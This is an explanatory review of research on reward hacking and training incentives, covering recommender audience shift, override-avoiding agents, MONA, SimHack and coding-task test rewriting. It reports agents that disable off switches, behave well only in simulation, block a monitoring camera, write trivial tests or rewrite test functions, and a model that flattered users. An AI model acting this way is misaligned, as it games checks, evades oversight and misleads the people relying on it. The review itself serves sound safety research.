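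Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time and selected among them for accuracy every 10 steps. Over 20 trials, selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also sped up changes in who used the service and what they liked. Users' interests also changed more overall. A single type of user typically came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps. Results were similar under other settings, provided that the initial audience was fairly evenly split among user types and its makeup changed faster than users' interests did.

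Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy and found that selection produced more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it produced less. They suggest that only relatively strong learners can pick up on the incentive.

A threshold at 60% accuracy would be interesting, but accuracy is a poor measure of ability here. A narrower audience is easier to predict, so some recommenders may have passed 60% because their audience had already changed. Selection also speeds up learning, so recommenders could reach a low accuracy before their audience changed much. This might explain the smaller shift below 60%.

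In this simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the service develop different audiences, so what a recommender learns in one copy may be wrong in the next.

### Four responses to an override

Besides time, an algorithm can fail to account for a supervisor's interventions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose supervisor can replace their chosen action, for instance by steering a self-driving car back onto the road. Some algorithms produce agents that avoid being overridden, and others produce agents that act as if nobody could override them.

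Three of the four algorithms they analysed keep a table of values, Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward after action a in state s. After each step, they update the value of the action that was actually carried out, moving it towards:

reward + γ × value of the next state

Here γ is the discount factor. The algorithms differ in how they value the next state:

- **Q-learning** uses the highest Q-value available there. This assumes that the agent will be free to take its best action, so a future override never lowers the estimate.
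- **Virtual Sarsa** draws an action from the agent's own policy and uses its Q-value, even if the supervisor carries out a different action.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the Q-value of the action that is really carried out. A state becomes less valuable if the supervisor tends to force a bad action there.

The fourth method, evolution strategies, makes random changes to the whole policy and uses no table. It measures the total reward of each variant and moves towards the variants that score best, so anything that affects total reward, including overrides, influences the policy it learns.

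Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values of an optimal policy for a world without overrides, as long as they keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa takes account of future overrides but ignores any override of the current action. It may also have no policy to converge to, as in the paper's three-action example, where every candidate policy makes some other action look better.

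Langlois and Everitt describe two ways an agent can avoid being overridden. It can change its situation, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can make its policy look acceptable to the supervisor. A diagram of the environment alone allows incentives for both, whichever algorithm trains the agent. Langlois and Everitt instead draw the decision problem that each algorithm solves, which may differ from the real one. In their diagrams, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither incentive, Empirical Sarsa has only the incentive to change the agent's situation, and evolution strategies have both.

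### An agent that behaves well in simulation

In the main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

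The table shows what each method learned, with an honest policy for comparison. The average rewards follow from the numbers above.

| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
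| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each method learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Evolution strategies found the best policy, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, but needed orders of magnitude more data than the other three methods. Those three started out honest because of how they broke ties, and earned a reward close to 2. Training then lowered their reward while bringing them closer to what their algorithms optimize, which was different from the reward they received.

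Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the safest of the four algorithms, even though they earn the least, because they exploit the flaw openly and so alert the supervisor to it.

Two small grid worlds show a drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which 90% of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Every run of a given method gave the same result (the paper gives the number of runs as both 10 and 15).

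A supervisor's override and the effects of whisky are the same kind of event to a learning algorithm, because both replace the action the agent chose. Designers can distinguish them by recording the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it. Q-learning then treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid it.

### Policy gradients and penalties for being stopped

PPO and GRPO, the main algorithms for training language models, are policy-gradient methods. Langlois and Everitt didn't analyse this family in full, but they included one member, REINFORCE, in an extra experiment. The policy chooses among three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tends to carry out the one the policy makes least likely. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55, while Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best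 action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best two and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of its behaviour to later work.

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) covers a simpler case, in which a fixed rule takes over in certain states. The policy gradient then gets no signal from the steps that the rule controls, so the policy can remain unreliable in those states. But the algorithm still credits the agent's earlier actions with later rewards, including any that an override lowers. In principle, a policy-gradient agent could therefore learn to avoid states where overrides lower its reward, as Empirical Sarsa does.

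Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, with only 30 variants per round. By Langlois and Everitt's analysis, this kind of training could reward a model for avoiding overrides. Qiu and colleagues' tests on arithmetic and concise answers don't involve overrides. They report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning.

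Some developers deliberately give agents an incentive to avoid interventions by penalizing each one. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground. A lander trained with an existing method that optimizes only for avoiding interventions learned to stay off the ground. The policies with the fewest interventions form a face of the polytope of possible policies, and many policies on that face may never do the task. The paper's method also penalizes distance from a prior policy that contains some information about the task, and a lander trained with it touched down successfully.

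An agent may behave differently after an override for reasons other than an incentive. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended Langlois and Everitt's model to drones that rely on a memory of past observations. Overrides during flight disrupted this memory, so the drones lost track of their surroundings and were more likely to collide after regaining control. The higher risk came from this disruption rather than from an attempt to avoid overrides. A network that took account of interruptions had 74% fewer collisions after them.

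### Outer loops in current practice

Language-model developers also select among trained models, though usually in fewer rounds than population-based training uses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous responses. It reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that some developers could choose to publish only their best result. Choosing one of 27 variants applies at most 2.3 nats of optimization pressure, by the best-of-n formula.

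Some of that pressure selects for luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Voters also judge individual responses, so their votes don't measure whether a model changes its users in ways that help it later. This kind of selection can favour a style that voters like, but it lacks the longer horizon that revealed the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

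Retraining on deployment data comes closer, because earlier versions of the model may have influenced the users who supply the data. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor described training its Composer model on live user interactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions.

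This training produced two reward hacks. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as broken commands to read a file, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Each penalized failure made the other responses less likely, so probability could shift to broken calls even though discarded examples couldn't directly reinforce them. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

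In both cases the algorithm did not account for a disadvantage, whereas ordinary training in Krueger and colleagues' tests missed a benefit. Neither hack required a long horizon, and Jackson and colleagues report no sign that Composer learned to change its users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case with both retraining and selection. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

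OpenAI's trials also track usage patterns, which could register effects that build up over many conversations, and in that respect they resemble the outer loop in the recommender experiment. But OpenAI mainly blames the combination of training changes, which it thinks weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The ratings could reward flattery directly, within a single conversation, so the episode doesn't show that selection revealed a hidden incentive. Testing that would require a comparison like Krueger and colleagues', in which the same training is run with and without the selection step.

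## A diagram's prediction tested by changing the training horizon

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained language model agents on the same tasks with the same rewards and varied only whether an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Causal influence diagrams of the two kinds of training imply different incentives, so this is probably the most direct test yet of a diagram's prediction on trained language models.

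### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the sum of the rewards that follow it, so an early action can become more common because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA adjusts each action according to the reward for that step alone:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

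Ignoring later rewards is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly every language-model training framework sets the discount factor to 1, which counts a reward in full however late it arrives.

A purely short-sighted agent would often be useless, because many worthwhile steps help only later. The approval term makes up for this by having an overseer, either a person or another model, judge how useful each step looks for the rest of the task without seeing the outcome. Under MONA, a coding agent could learn to write notes for its own later use if the overseer thinks notes are helpful, but it would have no reason to learn to plant an odd comment that happens to raise its score three steps later.

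The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. It does not address single bad actions that earn a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because they think single steps are easier to evaluate. The agent also misses good plans that no overseer would have foreseen. Their example is the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

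### The two diagrams

In both diagrams, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the task. Each state also affects a reward. All of these rewards are utility nodes under ordinary training, but under MONA the only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval. The action still affects later states and rewards under MONA, but no arrow leads from them to the current step's utility.

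Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem, which they prove by applying the path criterion to each diagram. When an agent in ordinary training chooses an action, it has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent has one only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

The theorem's claim about ordinary training is slightly too strong, because a path shows only that the diagram allows an incentive. Its claim about MONA, where the path is missing, is sound, and the safety argument depends on this second claim.

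But the diagrams treat each step as a separate decision, while in a language model the same network makes all of them. An update that rewards the second step can also change what the model writes in the first, and the diagram has no arrow for this effect. Krueger and colleagues had already found short-sighted learners that acted on incentives for later reward, so the outcome was not certain in advance.

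### Writing tests and then passing them

In the test-writing task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solves short Python problems in two steps, first turning a description of the problem into ten unit tests and then writing a program. A fixed copy of the same model rates each test, giving 1 if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 otherwise. The rater ignores whether the tests cover the whole problem. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. The agent can therefore cheat by writing correct tests that are trivial to pass.

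Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, with ten random seeds for each method, and used held-out tests to measure true reward. Ordinary training produced a high proxy reward but poor held-out scores, while MONA produced a lower proxy reward and much better programs.

Transcripts show the hack developing in stages. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious coding mistakes, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. In one problem, the agents had to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letters of every word. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole phrases. The training curves did not yet clearly show hacking.

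By about step 500, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on programs that return a constant.

The reward weights help explain why the rater did not prevent this under ordinary training. The test rating counts only a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose an agent's programs pass 70% of its honest tests and all of its trivial ones. Switching to trivial tests adds 0.3 to its reward, and even a rater that gave every trivial test a zero could take away only 0.1. On the sorting problem, an agent that already knows how to sort gains only 0.016, because returning the list unchanged saves eight characters. The agent may have learned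 the habit on harder problems and carried it over.

Under MONA, the agent still has a reason to write easy tests, because they are easier to get right. Two of the MONA agent's ten tests for the capitalization problem had wrong expected outputs, so the set would score at most 0.86 on the rater's scale, while ten copies of one correct test would score 1. The agent therefore had a small incentive within the first step to simplify its tests, but at that stage it had not done so. The theorem doesn't explain why, since it doesn't rule out incentives from the immediate reward.

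The second step also allowed a single-step hack, in which the agent's code checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that their agent sometimes did this with a long series of if-statements. The penalty for long code removed the incentive for this hack, which MONA would otherwise have rewarded.

### Tasks built to contain the hack

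Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve most problems like these, which left training little to improve. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a prompt telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without this prompt, ordinary training still led to hacking, but MONA taught the agent nothing new. The prompt therefore casts more doubt on whether MONA improves agents than on whether a long horizon causes the hack. It may still have made poor tests more common at the start, and the researchers think it subtly affected exploration.

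The overseer did not get this prompt, so it was a better programmer than the agent. MONA is meant for the opposite case, where the agent is too capable for its overseer to follow.

In their post, Farquhar and colleagues say they worked hard to make hacking easy to observe and to produce it with simple training. When a reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being hackable, one of the researchers replied that they had tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work. The experiment therefore shows what changing the horizon does when a hack is easy to find, but it provides little evidence about how often long-horizon training creates such hacks. Ten seeds are also too few to rule out exceptions. Even if all ten MONA runs showed no hacking, it could still occur in up to 26% of such runs.

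An experiment in an appendix to the paper did not go as predicted. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each earned the difference between its private limit and the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, because training covered the whole series. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, and their rewards spiked when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

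The researchers blame the training setup, which had much longer episodes and updates from more than one agent. The incentive may also have been weaker than they assumed. In the last auction of a series, an agent can gain by outbidding a partner who bids a penny, since the partner has no later auction in which to retaliate. If both agents expect this, they have less reason to cooperate in the auction before it, and so on back to the first.

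### Simple hacks before coordinated ones

In another two-step task, about loan applications, the agent's decisions came to depend on an attribute it was not supposed to use, but only under ordinary training. This task also showed that a simple hack can come before a complicated one.

To test how much the agent's two steps depended on each other, Farquhar and colleagues gave its first-step output to a frozen copy of the original model, let that model make the decision, and measured how much the reward fell. Early in ordinary training the drop was small, because the agent had learned a hack that relied on the original model's existing behavior and needed little coordination between the steps. The drop grew as the agent found a better hack, in which it had adapted its second step to its first.

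By the end of training, the loss was similar to the figure for MONA, about 50%. But the MONA agent had just learned to make better decisions in the second step and wasn't hacking. The measure therefore shows how much an agent relies on what it learned about the second step, and is evidence of a coordinated hack only when other tests have shown that the agent is hacking.

This order probably arises because coordinated behaviour is rarer at the start. Suppose the two halves of a hack each appear in 1 of 100 attempts, independently of each other. Both appear together in only 1 of 10,000 attempts. A hack that needs only the first half is 100 times more common, so training can reinforce it much sooner. Once the first half is common, the second half is rewarded nearly every time it appears. An agent can therefore learn a multi-step hack in stages, without ever planning all of it.

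### Longer horizons in a camera gridworld

The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer horizons in a small gridworld. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves.

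The researchers computed the agent's policy by value iteration, which works backwards to find the best action in every state. Running it for M rounds gives the best policy for an agent with a horizon of M, meaning one that counts only the next M rewards. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew.

An example with invented numbers and no approval term shows why. Suppose the honest route takes 6 moves and the hack takes 15. An agent that looks 5 moves ahead sees no reward, so it has no reason to push a box anywhere. With a horizon of 6 to 14 moves, the honest route is the best plan and earns 0.94. From 15 moves on, the hack is better because it earns 1.85. The switch is sudden for any one starting position, but distances vary between positions, so the share that lead to hacking can rise gradually as the horizon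 grows. If the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, hacking could first appear at a longer horizon.

The researchers set the approval term to the value of each state under a policy that pushes in only one box, with varying amounts of random noise. With accurate approval, the fully short-sighted agent did the task as intended. As approval became noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but it could still do so without hacking at some horizon. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

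Value iteration finds optimal policies, so these results don't show whether a trained network would find the hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also trained small networks with PPO, ten times for each method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the data they released. After ordinary training, agents hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

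A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The horizon therefore gives only rough control over how much reward or hacking an agent will find.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Short-sighted training did not prevent hacking when the approval was based on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task after the agent's first step and used the resulting reward as approval. The agent's decisions again came to depend on the forbidden attribute.

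The diagram explains this failure. If approval depends on what happens later, a path runs from the first action through later states to the approval, and the incentive on those states returns. The theorem about MONA covers only diagrams without that path.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct approval by how safe they expect them to be. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone. In the main experiments, the overseer instead judged how useful the step would be if the agent carried on. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the whole task and rewards the step for the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Prediction markets rank in between. Traders might foresee that a step will lead to a high reward through a hack and bid up its price, and the overseer would then approve the step without knowing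 why.

The researchers also prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the approval for each step equals the highest future reward still achievable. They offer this as evidence that the method can perform well. But if the reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be a hack. In the gridworld, if the overseer approved moves based on how much proxy reward the agent could still collect, it would approve of blocking the camera, and an agent that looks only one step ahead would block it. The MONA diagram would still show no incentive on any later state.

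### Why removing an incentive is not enough

Without the later reward, training no longer pushes the agent towards the hack, but that does not by itself push the agent away from it. In the worked calculation, a payoff gap of zero leaves the cheating rate unchanged, so an agent that cheats in 1% of attempts before training still does so afterwards. Training can eliminate the cheating only if the gap is negative.

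The gap was negative in the gridworld. Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that always hacked, and MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. MONA's approval came from a policy that never needs to block the camera, so moves that set up the hack scored lower than moves towards the hole. An overseer that was neutral about the setup moves would not have pushed the agent away from them.

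A hack can also appear because its first step happens to earn immediate reward, or because each step looks good to the overseer. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues raise a further possibility, which they trace largely to Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. A model might have learned goals that differ from its reward, and might choose a step now that commits its later self to those goals. Reinforcement learning under MONA gives it no incentive to do this, but the theorem describes an agent that maximizes the utility in the diagram, and such a model would maximize something else.

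### Extensions and a contrasting case

Heath then replaced the gridworld's exact approval with approval learned from examples. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

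The learned approval also loses MONA's main advantage, which is that MONA is supposed to work when no one can recognize the hack. This approval is the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking, so the overseer has to learn what the hack looks like.

The language-model experiments are harder to repeat than the gridworld because parts of Google DeepMind's training procedure are proprietary. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained open language models on text versions of other gridworlds but did not test MONA. In one, a boat is meant to complete laps of a track but earns a proxy reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters all learned to move back and forth on a single tile. At the two largest sizes, the proxy reward reached about 22 while the true reward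 ended near zero.

A much larger model that completed laps without training on the task received a proxy reward of about 24. If the episodes were equally long, the hack and honest laps yielded nearly the same reward. The smaller models probably learned the hack because they came across it first, and Çağatan and Zhao report that these models never tried a full lap during training. The hack yields its reward within two moves, so a shorter horizon would do little to discourage it.

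In two of the other gridworlds, Çağatan and Zhao tried an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps more precisely, and the models failed in the same ways. Assigning credit more precisely differs from shortening the horizon, because a step can still get credit for a later reward. It also cannot reinforce a safe strategy that the model never tries.

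## When reward hacking takes over in training on coding tasks

On coding tasks, unlike in the boat gridworld, models try the honest approach from the first step, and training reinforces whatever passes the tests. Researchers have recorded hundreds of these training runs from start to finish, many with the same model and the same loophole. These records show in the most detail so far how long models take to start acting on an incentive.

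### What a loophole pays

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and sets the reward. For coding tasks, the program usually runs the model's code against a set of tests. This is inexpensive and consistent, but it rewards anything that passes, so a trick that passes more often than honest work has a positive payoff gap.

In *SimHack*, code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and code that also passes the real tests or satisfies a weaker check earns 3 more. A model that solves 20% of the problems but can always satisfy the weaker check would gain an average of 2.4 points per attempt by hacking, though it would gain nothing on problems it always solves.

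GRPO, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, makes the difficulty of a problem matter even more. It takes several attempts at the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by their standard deviation. If all the code compiles and k of n attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a score of:

√((n − k) / k)

A hack that is the only pass among 16 attempts scores 3.9. If eight honest solutions also pass, the same hack scores 0.9, and if all 16 attempts pass, it scores zero. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve.

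Some shortcuts succeed less often than honest work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team sorted a coding agent's attempts at real software tasks by behaviour and counted how many passed. Attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts and 47% for those in which it tampered with the tests. These are only correlations, though. If the agent tampers mainly when it is stuck, tampering could improve its chances on those problems and still have a low pass rate.

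### The same loophole with different onsets

SimHack draws on 325 training runs with 33 recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. The starting models were the 0.6 and 4 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, and the problems were medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site.

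The researchers built two loopholes. In the first, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution but isn't shown the function's code, and it can write its own version that passes any solution. In the second, the weaker check runs only the examples in the prompt, so the model can hard-code their answers. All but 20 of the runs used the first loophole.

Onset is the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. With the first loophole, an attempt can count as a hack because the model's own test function is too weak, even if the solution is correct or the attempt earns no extra reward. Onset therefore marks when the behaviour became common, which may not be when it began to earn extra reward.

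For a given loophole, the causal influence diagram is the same for every training recipe. But the onset of reward hacking, the point in training when it takes over, varied a great deal between recipes that started from the same model, and between repeated runs of one recipe. The starting rate of hacking did not determine onset either. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more before training took substantially longer to reach onset.

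Onset came at an earlier step with more attempts per problem, probably because a larger batch is more likely to contain a rare hack. But raising attempts per problem from 16 to 64 also raises the total per step from 256 to 1,024, so a run that reaches onset at an earlier step may have used just as many attempts to get there.

Putting easy problems first, a common choice in training, also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems for the end, when few honest solutions compete with any hack the model has found. This explanation fits the GRPO formula, which gives the highest score to a lone hack on a hard problem.

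Even the update rule can affect whether reward hacking takes over. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps because the model had learned to use the loophole. When they restricted updates to directions learned from clean examples, reward hacking did not take over for at least 200 steps.

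### Simulating a run before training

SimHack is also the name of the simulator that the researchers built to predict onset for a recipe they haven't run. It ignores the network's parameters and tracks only how often the model solves each problem, hacks it, or does something else. A simulation works as follows:

1. Estimate the three probabilities for each problem from the untrained model's attempts (1,024 per problem for the first loophole).
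2. Pick the problems that the recipe schedules for this step, and draw attempts at random from their current probabilities.
3. Score the attempts much as GRPO would, and use the scores to update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.
4. Repeat until the end of training, then run the whole simulation again, 100 times in all, to get a range of onset dates.

The third step contains everything that the simulator has to learn. For each problem, let Δ be how far training has moved the log-odds of hacking, relative to doing something else, from their starting value. Leaving out a term that smooths changes over time, the update is:

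new Δ = Δ + η × (A × Δ + b)

Here η follows the learning rate, b is the push from the latest batch, and A strengthens or weakens the movement so far. If A were zero and b constant, the log-odds would rise in a straight line, as on the idealized learning curve. In SimHack, A and b depend on which problems in the batch produced hacks or correct solutions, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on another more likely.

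The researchers fit the numbers that determine A and b to a few real runs, called reference runs, choosing the values that make the behaviour recorded in those runs most probable. They then keep these values fixed and change the recipe.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack on ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast the median onset of reward hacking for eight recipes on the larger model. They compared these forecasts with real runs, and did the same for forecasts based on five real runs of each target recipe.

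| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 attempts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
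| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking never took over at the lower learning rate, because the researchers record the last step as the onset for such runs. Without that row, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

SimHack's forecasts beat those from real runs partly because of how the comparison works. The researchers made ten runs per recipe and used five to forecast the other five. When hacking takes over late in one half, it tends to take over early in the other, which inflates the error. A forecast that perfectly matched the ten runs taken together would still miss each half by roughly 12%, so SimHack's average error of 11.3% is about as good as the variation between runs allows.

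SimHack also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order, against 0.67 for the five real runs. It predicted the early runs less well. A cautious developer would want to know the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking, and here SimHack was only slightly better than five real runs. For the recipe with 32 attempts per problem, its loss was almost four times as high.

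The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model takes about 49, so the method starts to save computation after about three recipes.

The researchers then used SimHack to choose problem orderings that would delay hacking. They designed candidates by hand, picked the four that looked most promising in simulation, and trained models on them. Onset came after 96.6% more steps on average than with four ordinary orderings. Before onset, the models also solved slightly more problems honestly, a relative gain of 4.7%.

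This is strong evidence that the order of problems matters and weaker evidence that the simulator was needed to find a good order. The researchers don't report real runs for the designs that SimHack ranked low, and those might have done well too. The ordinary orderings also included one that put easy problems first, which makes the improvement look larger. The correlation of 0.79 between simulated and real onset across all eight orderings is better evidence of the simulator's contribution.

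### How much the starting rate tells

SimHack cites an experiment that isolates the effect of the starting rate. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model writes stories about an ancient forest and earns a hidden reward for using a particular word, with a separate run for each word. The last column of the table gives the idealized learning curve's predictions, with the curve's speed set to match the result for "forgotten".

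| Hidden word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories have it | Idealized curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 29 |

The idealized curve fits "midnight" but predicts onset much too early for "Tuesday". Under ordinary gradient ascent, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the starting rate when that rate is low, so a delay of 18 steps for "midnight" would imply about 175 for "Tuesday". The actual delay for "Tuesday" was probably not far above 100 steps, since 47.7% of stories contained the word at step 100 and the share was still rising. Real training therefore fell between the two curves.

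The starting rates for the rare words are very uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of 1 in 640, so Prime Intellect probably counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. A count of one is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. Prime Intellect concludes that a model can discover a hack during training however low the hack's starting rate. Its results fit that claim, but they don't test anything much rarer than 1 in 640.

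Another set of runs kept the hidden word and its reward the same but changed the visible task, which was to write a short text that satisfies up to nine rules. When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, it almost never did, and the hidden word took over in 38 steps. When the only rule was the easiest one, which the model always satisfied, the hidden word took over in 47 steps. When the model earned partial credit on seven rules and could gradually improve, the takeover took 77 steps. In the first two cases, nearly all attempts earned the same visible reward, so the hidden word determined which attempts training reinforced.

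A ban on words containing the letter "v" made hacking more likely, even though it also covered the hidden word, "silver". The ban made the visible task harder, so the model had less to gain from doing that task properly.

### Failed hacks, honest work, then successful hacks

A single starting rate can also hide the fact that hacks differ in how well they work. *From Rebound to Remedy* used LeetCode problems and the same point values as SimHack, and gave two models permission to rewrite the test function without suggesting that they do so. The models were Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B. Both went through three stages:

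- **Steps 0 to 10.** Many attempts rewrote the tests from the very first step, but most of them failed. The models wrote real tests, which their own solutions then didn't pass.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** The models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **After step 25.** The models went back to rewriting, but now replaced the tests with print statements that could not fail. Hacking dominated from then on.

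The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. The researchers suggest that the honest stage taught the models what counts as a passing output, which made the later hack possible. But a simpler explanation would produce the same curve. Suppose half of the attempts at the start are rewrites that never pass, honest work passes 20% of the time, and one attempt in 10,000 is a rewrite that always passes. On the idealized learning curve, with fixed payoffs, the share of rewrites of either kind falls from 50% to 23% by step 7 and exceeds 90% by step 14. The share falls at first because honest work replaces the failing rewrites, then rises because the successful rewrite, which has been growing from the start, replaces honest work.

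This may help explain why the starting rate was a poor guide in SimHack, where failed hacks count as hacks. A policy could start with a high rate even if few of its hacks worked.

Two further tests support the view that a model's return to hacking depends on how much reward it earns from honest work. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third stage, while Llama solved fewer and still reached it. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower they set this limit, the sooner hacking returned.

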